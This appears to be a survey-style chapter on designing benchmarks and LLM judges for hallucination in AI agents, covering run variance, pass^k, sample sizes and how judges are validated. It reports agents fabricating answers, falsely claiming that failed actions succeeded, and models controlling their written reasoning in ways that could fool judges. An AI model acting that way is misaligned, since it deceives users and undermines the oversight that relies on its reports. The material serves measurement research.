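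*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The repeats made it possible to separate the scaffold's effect from chance. On average, the choice of model explained 58% of the variance in scores and the choice of scaffold 12%. Another 12% came from particular scaffolds suiting particular models, and the remaining 18% from differences between repeated runs. On complex data tasks, where success was rare, those differences accounted for 40% of the variance, slightly more than the choice of model did.

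These shares depend on which models and scaffolds a study includes. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a study of programming agents, Claw-SWE-Bench, in which changing the scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and changing the model shifted them by 29.4.

None of these studies measured hallucination, but the results for GPT-5.4 on LexAgentHallu showed that scaffolds affect it too. Summarising or dropping old steps is one way, since an agent that repeats a step missing from its history is not hallucinating. Scaffolds also affect hallucination by ending runs early. In two kinds of medical task, Wang and colleagues found that the share of runs ending with an answer differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds, while scores on questions that every scaffold answered mostly differed by only 2 to 6 points. An agent that runs out of time before it answers has had less chance to make something up, so a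 benchmark should report unfinished runs separately and not count them as faithful.

The simplest remedy is to test every model in the same scaffold, at a fixed version, but no single scaffold is fair to all models. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code, also made by Anthropic, and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than a percentage point across four scaffolds. A shared benchmark should therefore use at least two reference scaffolds and publish the results for each. Developers could also submit results from their own scaffolds, labelled as results for the model and scaffold together.

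Snapshots fix everything the model sees, including the scaffold's prompt, but that prompt can still affect how well a model does. MIRAGE-Bench's snapshots come from five agent designs, depending on the environment. A model that does badly on the software-repair cases may be struggling with the prompt format used there as well as with the situation.

### Websites, tools and simulated users

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists outside services among the sources of randomness in agent tests, along with model sampling and scoring design. A search engine may return different pages a month later, and an online shop may remove a product. Such changes can alter the correct response, for example when a website adds a field that was supposed to be missing.

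Yao and colleagues avoid this by rebuilding outside services on the testing machine with fixed starting data. Every run also needs a fresh copy of these services, because if an agent takes the company's code repositories offline in the first run, they will already be offline in the second.

Where a local copy is impractical, a team can record what a tool returns and play it back later. This works only if the agent repeats a recorded call. A new search query has no stored answer, and returning an empty page would test something new, whether the agent invents results. The team should mark runs that include unrecorded calls and report how many there were.

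The wording of the task also has to stay the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents five paraphrases of each task, and separately introduced tool failures and renamed the fields in tool responses. Most models handled the failures and renamed fields well, but they differed much more in how well they handled paraphrases. A fixed wording makes a test repeatable, but the only way to find out whether the result depends on the wording is to run some cases in several wordings.

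Simulated users are harder to control because they are language models themselves and vary for the same reasons that agents do. One unexpected reply, such as Sarah Johnson's question about the inspection, can change the course of the conversation. A tester can write Sarah's critical reply in advance and let a model generate the small talk. If the whole conversation must be unscripted, the team should fix the simulated user's model, version, prompt and settings, and save every message. Otherwise, changes in the simulated user's behavior may make the agent look inconsistent.

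### At least one success, or success every time

Once a team has several runs of each case, the average is not the only useful summary. Two common measures describe what happens over k attempts:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed.

If a case has a probability p of success in each run and the runs are independent, then:

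pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

The value for the whole benchmark is the average of the values for each case. Calculating it from the average probability instead can give a different result. Suppose an agent is faithful in 80% of runs on average, and each case is run five times. If every case has a probability of 0.8, all five runs are faithful in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of cases. If half the cases have a probability of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, the average is still 0.8, but all five runs are faithful in (1.0⁵ + 0.6⁵)/2, or 54%, of cases.

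The second agent is easier to work with, because half the cases are completely safe and a team may be able to learn which half. The average rate of 80% does not show this difference, and neither does pass@5, which is above 99% for both agents.

pass@k suits tasks where somebody can check the results and keep the best one, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests. It is a poor measure of hallucination. An agent that sends a password to the wrong person cannot make up for it by sending the next four correctly. For actions like this, pass^k is closer to what a user needs to know.

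In practice nobody knows p. If a team has run a case m times and c of the runs were faithful, the estimate of pass^k for that case is the number of ways to choose k faithful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

If eight of ten runs are faithful and k = 5, this gives 56/252, or 22%. Calculating 0.8⁵ instead would give 33%. This second method overestimates on average, because 0.8 is only an estimate, and once raised to the fifth power, an estimate that is too high increases the result more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

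Real agents' chances of success vary widely between tasks. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of Bjarnason and colleagues' tasks in an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). With an equal chance on every task, its pass^5 would have been only about 0.5%. The agent solved some tasks reliably and others almost never, but its results on a large group in between varied from run to run.

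### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues, whose results appear on the Princeton leaderboard, measured the consistency of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026, and the latest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The τ-bench set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained errors. Every agent ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

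For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of successful runs, p, and calculate consistency as (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five give 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

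An overall reliability score, which also covers robustness to changes and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over the two years. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, even though the models became much more accurate.

These findings are a good reason to repeat runs, but they do not show how consistently agents avoid hallucination, because an agent that makes up the same answer five times has perfect consistency. Some of the variation may also come from GAIA's web pages or τ-bench's simulated customers rather than the agents. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. The consistency score depends on the number of runs as well. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because four or all five runs sometimes have the same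 outcome by chance. With ten runs the average would be 0.1. Consistency scores from studies with different numbers of runs therefore cannot be compared directly.

### How many runs, and what to record

The number of runs should depend on how small a difference the benchmark has to detect. Let σ be the standard deviation of a model's score between runs, and δ the smallest difference between two models that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about this many runs:

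n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points. At that σ, detecting a difference of 5 points between two models takes 2 runs per model, a difference of 2 points takes 9, and a difference of 1 point takes 36.

The same formula shows what MIRAGE-Bench would need. GPT-4o's overall hallucination rate had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so detecting a 5-point difference from a similar model would take 7 runs. On histories with repeated actions the standard deviation was 9.6 points, and the same difference would take 59 runs. A rate for one risk setting usually varies more than the overall rate because it rests on fewer cases. This gives the following rule:

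1. Decide on δ before seeing any results.
2. Run each model five times and calculate σ, using the larger value if two models differ.
3. Apply the formula, round up, and never use fewer than five runs.
4. If that is too expensive, merge categories or add cases, or state openly that the test can detect only larger differences.

Five runs is the minimum partly because σ has to be estimated from the runs. After three runs, the true σ could be from half to six times the estimate, and after five, from 0.6 to 2.9 times. Five is also the fewest runs that allow an estimate of pass^5. Five runs are still too few to show that an agent is reliable on a single case, because an agent that is faithful in all five could still have a 45% chance of hallucinating in the next. The formula also covers only variation between runs of the same cases, and a different set of cases would add further uncertainty.

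Yao and colleagues set a good example of record-keeping by listing the version of every scaffold, the temperature, the limit on input length and the maximum of 150 turns per run. For a shared hallucination benchmark, each team should record:

- Model: the provider, the exact version and the dates of the runs.
- Settings: temperature, reasoning effort, output limit and any random seed.
- Serving: for models the team runs itself, the software version, numerical precision, batch settings, and the type and number of processors.
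- Scaffold: its name and version, the full prompts, the tools, the way it shortens old history, and the limits on time and turns.
- Environment: the version and starting state of each website or program, and a dated copy of everything that outside tools returned.
- Simulated users: their model, version, instructions and settings, and every message they sent.
- Judge: the model, version, settings and rubric, since a judge can also change its verdict between runs.
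- Results: the trajectory and verdict for every case in every run, including runs that crashed, timed out or had to start again.

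## Designing an automated judge

After saving its runs, a team must decide which contain hallucinations, and there are usually too many for people to read. LexAgentHallu tested 18 agents on 3,414 questions, or about 61,000 runs if every agent attempted every question. At three minutes each, reading them would take about 3,100 hours. MIRAGE-Bench and LexAgentHallu both use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's behaviour against a written rubric. For some failures, however, a short program is cheaper and more reliable.

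### What each instrument can decide

A program can settle any question that has an exact answer in the log. One agent in MIRAGE-Bench kept clicking link 1492, and a program can detect that this number is not in the list of elements on the page. It can also check whether an action repeats the previous one, or whether a database holds the right booking at the end of a run.

Programs are bad at judging meaning. For example, DeepSeek's chat model told a colleague that Engineering had organised a meeting. Searching the agent's input for the word "Engineering" wouldn't reliably show whether the input supported this claim, because the word might appear in an unrelated list of departments, or the input might support the claim in other words. Even when an agent tries to click a button that doesn't exist, the cause can be ambiguous. An agent that writes 113 instead of a113 has probably mistyped the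 ID of a real button, but a program flags this error along with invented buttons.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. It could learn to recognise a summary that contradicts a tool's output, such as one that reports four meetings when the calendar shows three. A team can keep the classifier's files, so the classifier's verdicts won't change when a company updates a hosted model. But training one requires a lot of labelled data, which is scarce for agents. Liu and colleagues list 35,000 examples for HaluEval, a test of single answers, and 693 trajectories for AgentHallu. A classifier trained on so few trajectories might learn the quirks of AgentHallu's seven frameworks and fail on others.

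An LLM judge needs only a rubric, and it can assess whether a reply goes beyond the information the agent had. Given the agent's full input, the judge could detect that nothing in that input connects Engineering with the meeting. However, it costs more than a program, and it can misread the evidence or give different verdicts between runs.

Teams should reserve human review for cases where the rubric itself is in doubt. If an agent tells a colleague "probably a week, but I'd have to check", someone has to decide whether that is an invented answer or an honest guess, and write the decision into the rubric. To save experts' time when preparing reference answers for *MCP-AgentBench*, a test of how well agents use tools, Guo, Xu and colleagues had a model attempt each query several times and a judge mark the attempts. They then sent the experts only the queries with a low pass rate. A team scoring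 hallucinations could similarly send people the cases on which two judges disagree. It should add a random sample of the others, because two judges can agree and both be wrong.

### The judge in MIRAGE-Bench

Zhang and colleagues use o4-mini as their judge, with a separate prompt for each risk setting. The judge has to identify what makes the situation risky, then score how the agent dealt with it: 2 for a faithful action, 1 for an incomplete one and 0 for a hallucinated one. It also gives a short reason for the score. Only scores of 0 count towards the hallucination rate.

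Every prompt includes the agent's written reasoning and its action. The rest depends on the setting:

| Risk setting | What else the judge receives | What earns a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope queries | The colleague's question | Answering without the knowledge to do so, or overlooking the question |
| Unexpected transitions | The agent's previous action | Carrying on as if that action had worked |
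| Unachievable goals | The task | Acting as if the whole task were possible |
| Ill-specified instructions | The bug report, the false diagnosis and the correct fix | Accepting the diagnosis, or doing nothing |
| Repeated actions | The recent history | Repeating the action without noticing |
| Unresolved errors | The errors and warnings from the last test | Believing the bug is fixed, submitting the code, or doing nothing |
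| Pop-ups | Nothing | Clicking the pop-up because it seems useful |

A separate prompt for each setting lets the designers explain exactly what to look for, and one prompt covers every case in its setting. But the judge sometimes lacks information it needs. In pop-up cases, it receives neither the pop-up nor the page. If the agent clicks element 2020 without explaining why, the judge cannot identify 2020 as the "Get My Coupon" button. The low hallucination rates on pop-ups might therefore leave out some distracted clicks. A program would do better on these cases because the designers inserted the pop-up and know each button's number. It could treat "Close" as faithful and "Get My Coupon" as distracted.

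The prompt for unachievable goals has a similar weakness. It states that part of the task is impossible but doesn't identify that part or include the page. The judge can probably guess that "Heavy shoulder" is the missing column, but a missing column with an ordinary name would be much harder to spot. The designers could fix this by storing the missing item's name with each case and adding it to the prompt.

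For out-of-scope queries in TheAgentCompany, o4-mini judges each case in two calls. The first extracts the colleague's question from the page. The second gives a score based on that question and the agent's reasoning and action. Zhang and colleagues chose this method so that the judge could later work on live runs, where nobody knows the question in advance. In the stored cases they already had the question, because a model had written it. Extracting it again can introduce an error, which the second call cannot detect because it does not include the page.

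### Applying the out-of-scope rubric

Suppose an agent has to get a test report from a colleague, who answers that there are several and asks which release it is for. Nothing in the agent's input mentions a release. Here is how the rubric would score three possible responses:

| The agent's reasoning | Its action | Score | Basis in the judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They need to know the release, but my task doesn't name one." | Asks the user who set the task | 2 | The agent recognises that the question is "beyond its knowledge or responsibility" |
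| "They want to know the release. I'll look at the project page." | Opens the project page | 1 | The agent "does not realize it's beyond its scope" and looks for an answer |
| "They asked about the release. I'll let them know." | Writes "It's for release 4.2" | 0 | "Attempting to answer the question despite lacking sufficient knowledge or authority" |

Anyone who reuses this rubric should copy the judge's prompt rather than the summary printed before it in the paper. The summary gives a 2 to an agent that fabricates a response, which is the opposite of the prompt's instruction and presumably a mistake.

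The rubric handles these three responses sensibly, but a fourth agent might write "The message has been sent, so I'll wait for a response" and then wait. It also gets a 0, because it hasn't realised that the colleague has replied. Under MIRAGE-Bench's general definition this is a hallucination, since the agent's belief contradicts the page in front of it, even though the agent has made nothing up. The hallucination rate for this setting therefore includes both fabrications and failures to notice the reply. Zhang and colleagues observed such failures in some of the weaker models, so part of a weak model's rate may reflect poor reading. A developer would need to distinguish the two, because teaching a model to admit ignorance won't help it notice a message.

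A fifth agent is harder to score. It writes "I don't know which release this is, so I'll check the project page before replying", and opens the page. Under the rubric, acknowledging its limits fits a 2, but looking for the answer fits a 1. Many colleagues would consider this the best response of the five.

One remedy is to have the judge answer separate questions and leave the score to a fixed formula:

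1. Did the agent notice the reply?
2. Did it state anything as fact that its input does not support?
3. Did it acknowledge that it lacked the information?
4. What did it do next: answer, ask, search, wait or stop?

A no to the first question means inattention, and a yes to the second means invention. Teams can use the same verdicts whether they count both as hallucinations or only invention. The judge needs the agent's full input to answer the second question, but the current prompt doesn't include it.

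### Looking for gaps in a rubric

The other rubrics have gaps too. The one for repeated actions considers whether the agent mentions the repetition and whether it does something different, which makes four combinations, but it scores only three:

| | Tries something else | Repeats the action |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the repetition | 2 | No score |
| Does not mention it | 1 | 0 |

An agent that writes "This link has failed three times, but the page may be slow, so I'll try once more" falls into the empty cell. A program could fill in the columns exactly by comparing the new action with the old one. Zhang and colleagues used a string-matching script to find the loops, but they let the judge decide whether the next action continues them.

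Some of the benchmark's own examples don't fit its rubrics. Zhang and colleagues say the agent that couldn't use the chat program and filled a project plan with made-up salaries was hallucinating. But the rubric for unexpected transitions gives a 0 only to an agent that misses the failure. This agent noticed it and changed its method, so a judge following the wording literally could award a 2. The reverse happens in software repair, where one agent saw an error that its own edit had caused, dismissed it as unrelated and submitted the code. The paper presents this as an incomplete action, but the prompt gives a 0 to any agent that submits.

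The two rubrics for software repair also give a 0 when the agent takes no action, so a model whose output was cut off by a length limit would count as hallucinating. Teams should report such cases separately, like other unfinished runs.

Designers can find most of these problems without running a model. They can write a dozen short responses that cover every combination of what the agent noticed and what it did, and have two people score them using only the rubric. If the two disagree, or neither can find a score that fits, the rubric needs another rule.

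### A checklist for each case

In LexAgentHallu, Zhou and colleagues divide their 27 types of error among seven judge prompts, one for each category, so each call covers at most six types. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the relevant part of a checklist and the whole trajectory with its steps numbered. For each type of error, it answers yes or no, lists the affected steps, identifies the step where the error began and quotes the faulty text.

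The paper's example checklist is for a case in which a salesperson who may not sign contracts above 500,000 yuan signs one for a million and stamps it with the company's seal. The client had checked with the company's finance department, which confirmed the salesperson's position but did not mention the limit. The contract is valid under Article 172 of China's Civil Code, because the client had good reason to believe the salesperson had authority to sign. The checklist gives Article 172 as the expected article, includes a warning against confusing it with Article 171 on ordinary unauthorised agents, and lists the facts that matter, such as the seal. It marks errors about courts and deadlines as not applicable.

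The checklists are much more specific than a general instruction to look for legal mistakes, and a judge with little knowledge of Chinese law could use them. But they cover only legal errors, so for process errors, such as misreading a tool's output, the judge relies on general definitions.

The prompts also include rules for borderline cases, which other benchmarks could copy. An agent does not count as jumping to a conclusion if it states its answer first but then properly examines the alternatives. A wrong answer isn't a memory error if the agent restated the facts correctly. The judge also must not report a citation error just because the final answer is wrong. This rule is sensible because a judge that already knows the answer is wrong may report a citation error that isn't there.

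Splitting the work between prompts can cause one mistake to be counted more than once. Suppose an agent says that the salesperson's contract is invalid under Article 171. One prompt would record a misapplied citation, and another would record a confused concept and a wrong legal consequence, so a single mistake would count as three types of error. The prompt on citations has rules to keep its own categories apart, but they cannot stop another prompt from counting the same mistake again. Double counting may also partly explain why certain errors tend to occur together in LexAgentHallu's results.

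More questions also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly answered yes 2% of the time, independently for each of 27 types, it would find at least one error in about 42% of flawless runs (1 − 0.98²⁷). This makes the share of runs with any error the measure most vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. The method is also expensive because the judge reads every trajectory seven times, which takes about 430,000 calls for 61,000 runs.

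MIRAGE-Bench's general prompts take far less effort to write and work on new cases immediately. A reasonable compromise is to keep one prompt per setting and store a few facts with each case, such as the missing column or the evidence that contradicts a false diagnosis.

### How much of a run to read at once

The judge in MCP-AgentBench compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer and returns a pass or a fail, without reading the trajectory. Guo and colleagues argue that judging the intermediate steps would penalise agents unfairly, because agents can correct their own mistakes and most tasks have several valid solutions. They also consider finer-grained scores subjective and easier to manipulate.

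Those are good reasons when the aim is to measure success, but the method is poorly suited to detecting hallucinations. Under the instructions, the judge must treat specific external data in an answer as conclusive evidence that the agent used a tool, but an agent that invents a tool's output produces the same kind of data. Suppose an agent is asked for today's exchange rate, its call to the currency service fails, and it reports 7.12. The reference answer, written months earlier, gives 7.08. The judge cannot tell from the answer alone whether the rate is fresh or invented, but the log would show that the call had failed.

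Liu and colleagues compared two ways for a judge to read the full trajectory in AgentHallu. In the first, the judge receives the whole trajectory at once and identifies the step where the hallucination began. In the second, it receives one step at a time, checks after each whether a hallucination has occurred, and stops at the first one it finds.

| Judge | Correct step, whole run | Correct step, one at a time | Input tokens, whole run | Input tokens, one at a time |
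|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.7% | 42.7% | 7,426 | 25,454 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19.0% | 35.9% | 6,494 | 11,457 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 31.2% | 5,017 | 15,630 |
| Average | 24.3% | 36.6% | 6,312 | 17,514 |

All three judges were better at finding the origin of an error when they read the run step by step, probably because later steps could no longer distract them. Step-by-step reading made GPT-5 and DeepSeek slightly worse at deciding whether a run contained a hallucination, and Qwen slightly better.

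One reason may be that a judge reading step by step has to rule on each step without seeing how the run ends. It may flag a guess that the agent later checks and corrects. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of steps. With a false-alarm rate of 3% per step, a judge would wrongly stop in 22% of flawless runs with eight steps and 70% of those with forty.

The cost grows faster than the length of the run, because the judge rereads everything so far at each step. With n steps of equal length, it reads 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 steps instead of n, which is (n + 1)/2 times as much. For AgentHallu's average of 7.6 steps, this would be 4.3 times as much. The actual figure was 2.8 times, presumably because the judges often stopped early. For the longest run, with 43 steps, it could be up to 22 times.

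A benchmark can combine the two methods by having the judge first read each run as a whole to decide whether it contains a hallucination, then read only the flagged runs step by step to find where the hallucination began. With AgentHallu's average token counts, this takes fewer tokens than reading every run step by step as long as the first reading flags fewer than about 64% of the runs. If the benchmark reports only a hallucination rate, it can skip the second reading. Snapshots avoid this problem because each contains a single decision.

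### Judges that can look things up

Some errors are hard to judge from the text of a run. AgentHallu's judges were worst at locating errors in tool use, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the state of the environment is difficult to verify. A judge that could query the environment might do better, just as HalluHard's judge looks up the sources a model cites.

A tool would also help the judge check legal citations. One of LexAgentHallu's examples of a fabricated source is Article 1300 of the Civil Code, which has only 1,260 articles. The agents have a tool that returns the text of any article, but the judge works from its prompt alone. It has to recognise a non-existent source from its own knowledge and the checklist, and it could mistake a genuine but obscure source for a fabricated one. Giving the judge access to the agents' tool would settle most of these cases.

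In software repair, a judge could rerun the test script to see whether the bug is still there. In an office task, it could open the booking system to check whether the agent booked the room. The judge should work on a read-only copy of the environment saved at the end of the run, so that it cannot change the evidence and a second judge can examine the same state. The benchmark should also save every query the judge makes, because a judge with tools is also an agent and can misread what it finds.

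When a benchmark defines hallucination by the agent's context, the judge should search the agent's stored input to decide whether an answer had any basis. The rubric must limit the use of outside information to checking claims about the outside world, such as whether a booking exists. For example, if the judge looked up the meeting and found that Engineering did organise it, DeepSeek's answer would be true, but the agent would still have made it up.

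### When the written reasoning is missing or misleading

The judges in both MIRAGE-Bench and LexAgentHallu depend heavily on what the agent writes about its own thinking. In one example from MIRAGE-Bench, an agent stuck on link 1492 writes that it has clicked the link repeatedly without effect, and clicks 1488 instead. In another, the agent also clicks 1488 but writes only that it can't see the order on this page. The first agent gets a 2 and the second gets a 1, although they made the same click. Zhang and colleagues explain that the second agent may have escaped the loop by coincidence. That is possible, but under this rubric a model that keeps its reasoning hidden can never score more than 1 on these cases, however well it acts. The rubric for failed chat switches has the same effect. Both rubrics lower such a model's utility score without raising its hallucination rate.

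The rubrics for software repair handle missing reasoning better, because they still allow a score of 2 if the action is good. Elsewhere, missing reasoning can hide a hallucination, as it would have when the agent clicked "Company" instead of "Company eye".

The amount of visible reasoning can also vary between scaffolds. In LexAgentHallu, Zhou and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning in the LawThinker scaffold, so the judge saw only the dialogue. GPT-5.4 had fewer process errors there than in the other scaffolds, perhaps partly because the judge had less text in which to find them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-9B had more process errors in LawThinker than in any other scaffold.

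An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Recent tests suggest that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better able to control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. A judge that relies on this reasoning could pass an agent just for writing what the judge checks for.

A benchmark can measure how much this matters by judging each case twice, with and without the reasoning, and publishing the share of verdicts that change. It can also have agents send the user a short note with each finished task, describing anything they could not do as requested. A note such as "There is no 'Company eye' column, so I sorted by 'Company'" would show that the agent had noticed the mismatch. The user receives the note but not the agent's private reasoning, so the judge can count a false note as a separate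 failure.

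## Checking the judge against people

An LLM judge passes some hallucinated actions, which lowers the measured hallucination rate, and flags some faithful ones, which raises it. The judge's sensitivity is the share of hallucinations it catches, and its specificity is the share of faithful actions it passes. A team needs both figures to know whether its published rate is too high or too low, and can get them by having people score some of the same cases.

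When most answers are wrong, a high agreement rate doesn't show that a judge can recognise correct ones. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 48 of 50 answers from web agents. But the annotators had marked 43 of the 50 as wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them 43 times. The judge recognised six of the seven correct answers. With so few cases, its long-run rate of recognising correct answers could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

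### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of the cases that the benchmark will score, covering every failure type and every model under test.
2. Have at least two people label each case using the judge's rubric. They should not see the judge's verdict, each other's labels or the name of the model. Keep their original labels after they have settled their disagreements.
3. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each failure type, and publish the counts.
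4. Run the judge on the sample several times and count the verdicts that change.
5. Reorder and reword the judge's prompt without changing its meaning, and count again.
6. Repeat the check with judges from at least two other developers, and compare the judges' errors on each model's cases.

When hallucinations are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so a team may want to label extra cases from those the judge flagged. It then has to weight the results. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 cases, and people label 100 of the flagged cases and 100 of the others. They find 80 hallucinations among the flagged cases and 10 among the others. At these rates, the full set contains 240 hallucinations that the judge flagged and 70 that it missed, so its sensitivity is 77%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 80 of 90, or 89%.

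Labelling blind matters because people may defer to a verdict they have already seen. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, tests its annotators' reliability by comparing their labels with those a reviewer made before seeing theirs. Another way to measure specificity is to use runs known to be clean, where any flag is a false alarm. *trajectory-judge* (2026) does this with runs whose correct labels follow from how they were made. Matched controls can serve the same purpose in a hallucination benchmark, once someone has confirmed that the agent handled them faithfully.

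### MIRAGE-Bench's judge

Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of their judge, o4-mini, with human scores on 160 cases, spread roughly evenly over the three scores (hallucinated, incomplete and faithful). They made the same comparison for two models from other developers. They also ran o4-mini twice more at temperature 1, and tried two versions of its prompt with the parts reordered and the headings changed.

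| Comparison | Agreement, all cases | Agreement, hallucinated cases |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and people | 0.756 | 0.789 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people | 0.769 | 0.895 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and people | 0.769 | 0.806 |
| o4-mini and itself, first rerun | 0.849 | 0.845 |
| o4-mini and itself, second rerun | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| o4-mini with original and reordered prompt, first version | 0.875 | 0.950 |
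| o4-mini with original and reordered prompt, second version | 0.775 | 0.850 |

Overall, o4-mini judged two fewer of the 160 cases correctly than each of the other two judges. The 95% margin of error for each judge is about ±7 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 160) = 0.066), so this test is too small to rank the three.

Claude's lead on hallucinated cases is harder to interpret. Claude caught about six more of the roughly 55 cases than o4-mini did. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if Claude caught everything o4-mini caught plus about six others, but a more plausible one if each judge caught several that the other missed. Publishing the verdicts for each case would show which happened.

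The second reordered prompt meant the same as the original but changed 36 of the 160 scores, almost as many as the 39 on which o4-mini disagreed with people. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the judge is robust. Some of the changes were presumably between "incomplete" and "faithful", which would not affect the hallucination rate. Still, a team that tries several prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with people will partly be selecting for luck, so it should choose the prompt on one set of labelled cases and measure the judge's errors on another. Taking the majority verdict of several runs can also reduce random changes, but not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

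Zhang and colleagues don't report specificity for this check, the number of annotators or how often the annotators agreed. They don't say whether people or the judge assigned the scores used to balance the sample, and if the judge did, the figures need weighting. They also don't give results by risk setting. They say they sampled 20 cases from each setting, but the seven groups in their results would make only 140. Either way, each setting has only about seven hallucinated cases, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

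### How judges do on other agent benchmarks

Judges did worse on AgentHallu. Liu and colleagues had 13 models judge the recorded runs and scored their yes-or-no verdicts by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result for hallucinated and faithful runs. GPT-5 did best with 70.2, compared with 48.5 for random guessing. It judged 70.6% of the runs correctly, but calling every run hallucinated would have been correct for about 64%, and all eight open-weight models scored below that.

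The published figures also let us calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity. GPT-5 caught about 64% of the hallucinated runs and correctly passed about 83% of the faithful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught about 81% but passed only 48%, so it wrongly flagged more than half of the faithful runs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the responsible step in 41.1% of hallucinated runs, the best result of any model, against 32.7% for GPT-5. But if a model names a step only when it flags the run, both were right in about 51% of the hallucinated runs they flagged. Gemini's lead may therefore come entirely from flagging more runs.

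The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% at locating errors in tool use, the hardest kind to locate. Liu and colleagues' summary gives this figure right after the best model's 41.1%, which makes it look like that model's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 19.4%, and GPT-5 4.9%, which is below the 7.2% expected from random guessing.

Accuracy also fell as runs got longer. Across three models, the average share of correctly located steps dropped from 29.9% in runs of up to five steps to 11.4% in runs of eleven or more. Some drop is inevitable because the judge has more steps to choose from in a longer run. AgentHallu's filter removed easy cases, so all these figures understate how well judges would do on ordinary runs.

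*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on a broader range of questions about web agents. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs and recorded whether the agent had completed its task, caused side effects or repeated itself needlessly. None of the 12 LLM judges had a precision above 70% on task success, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had actually failed. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. For example, one check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it.

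A judge's reports can be reliable for one type of failure and almost useless for another. When GPT-4o mini received both a screenshot and the text of the final page, 92.5% of its reports of repetition were correct, but it found only 16.8% of the repetitive runs. Only 6.5% of its reports of side effects were correct. A single accuracy figure for this judge would therefore be a poor guide to how well it detects any particular type of failure.

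Some judges also accepted agents' false statements as true. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. This is a serious weakness in a hallucination test, because the judge has to detect such false statements.

Judges have improved since then, at least on task success. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six judging methods on five models, using 931 runs by agents that operate phones. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. A simple method that showed the judge up to 48 screenshots did as well as more elaborate ones. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, it led the runner-up by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so 931 labelled runs were too few to separate the top two. In cases that nearly every method got wrong, judges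 using one model mostly rejected successful runs, while those using another mostly accepted failed ones.

Newer models still have difficulty detecting subtle faults. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested 14 judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on the work of research agents. Each of the 472 test pairs consisted of an original run or report and a copy with one inserted fault. The judge scored the two separately and was correct if it gave the original a higher score. No judge was correct on more than 55% of pairs in any of the three main groups. The best judge also depended on the type of fault. Claude Opus 4.7 was correct on 53.0% of tool-use pairs but only 19.3% of reasoning pairs, while GPT-OSS-120B was correct on 27.3% and 45.7%, respectively.

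This scoring is harsh because a tie counts as a miss. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning, probably because it gave both versions the same score rather than preferring the faulty one. A judge asked directly whether a particular kind of fault is present, as in MIRAGE-Bench, might do better.

Inserted faults can also be too easy to find. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed this with runs from an agent playing a text game. They trained a simple classifier that looked only at the words of one step at a time. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs, apparently because the inserted errors had left traces in the wording. Claude Sonnet 5, which read the whole run, found the faulty step in only 57.2% of them.

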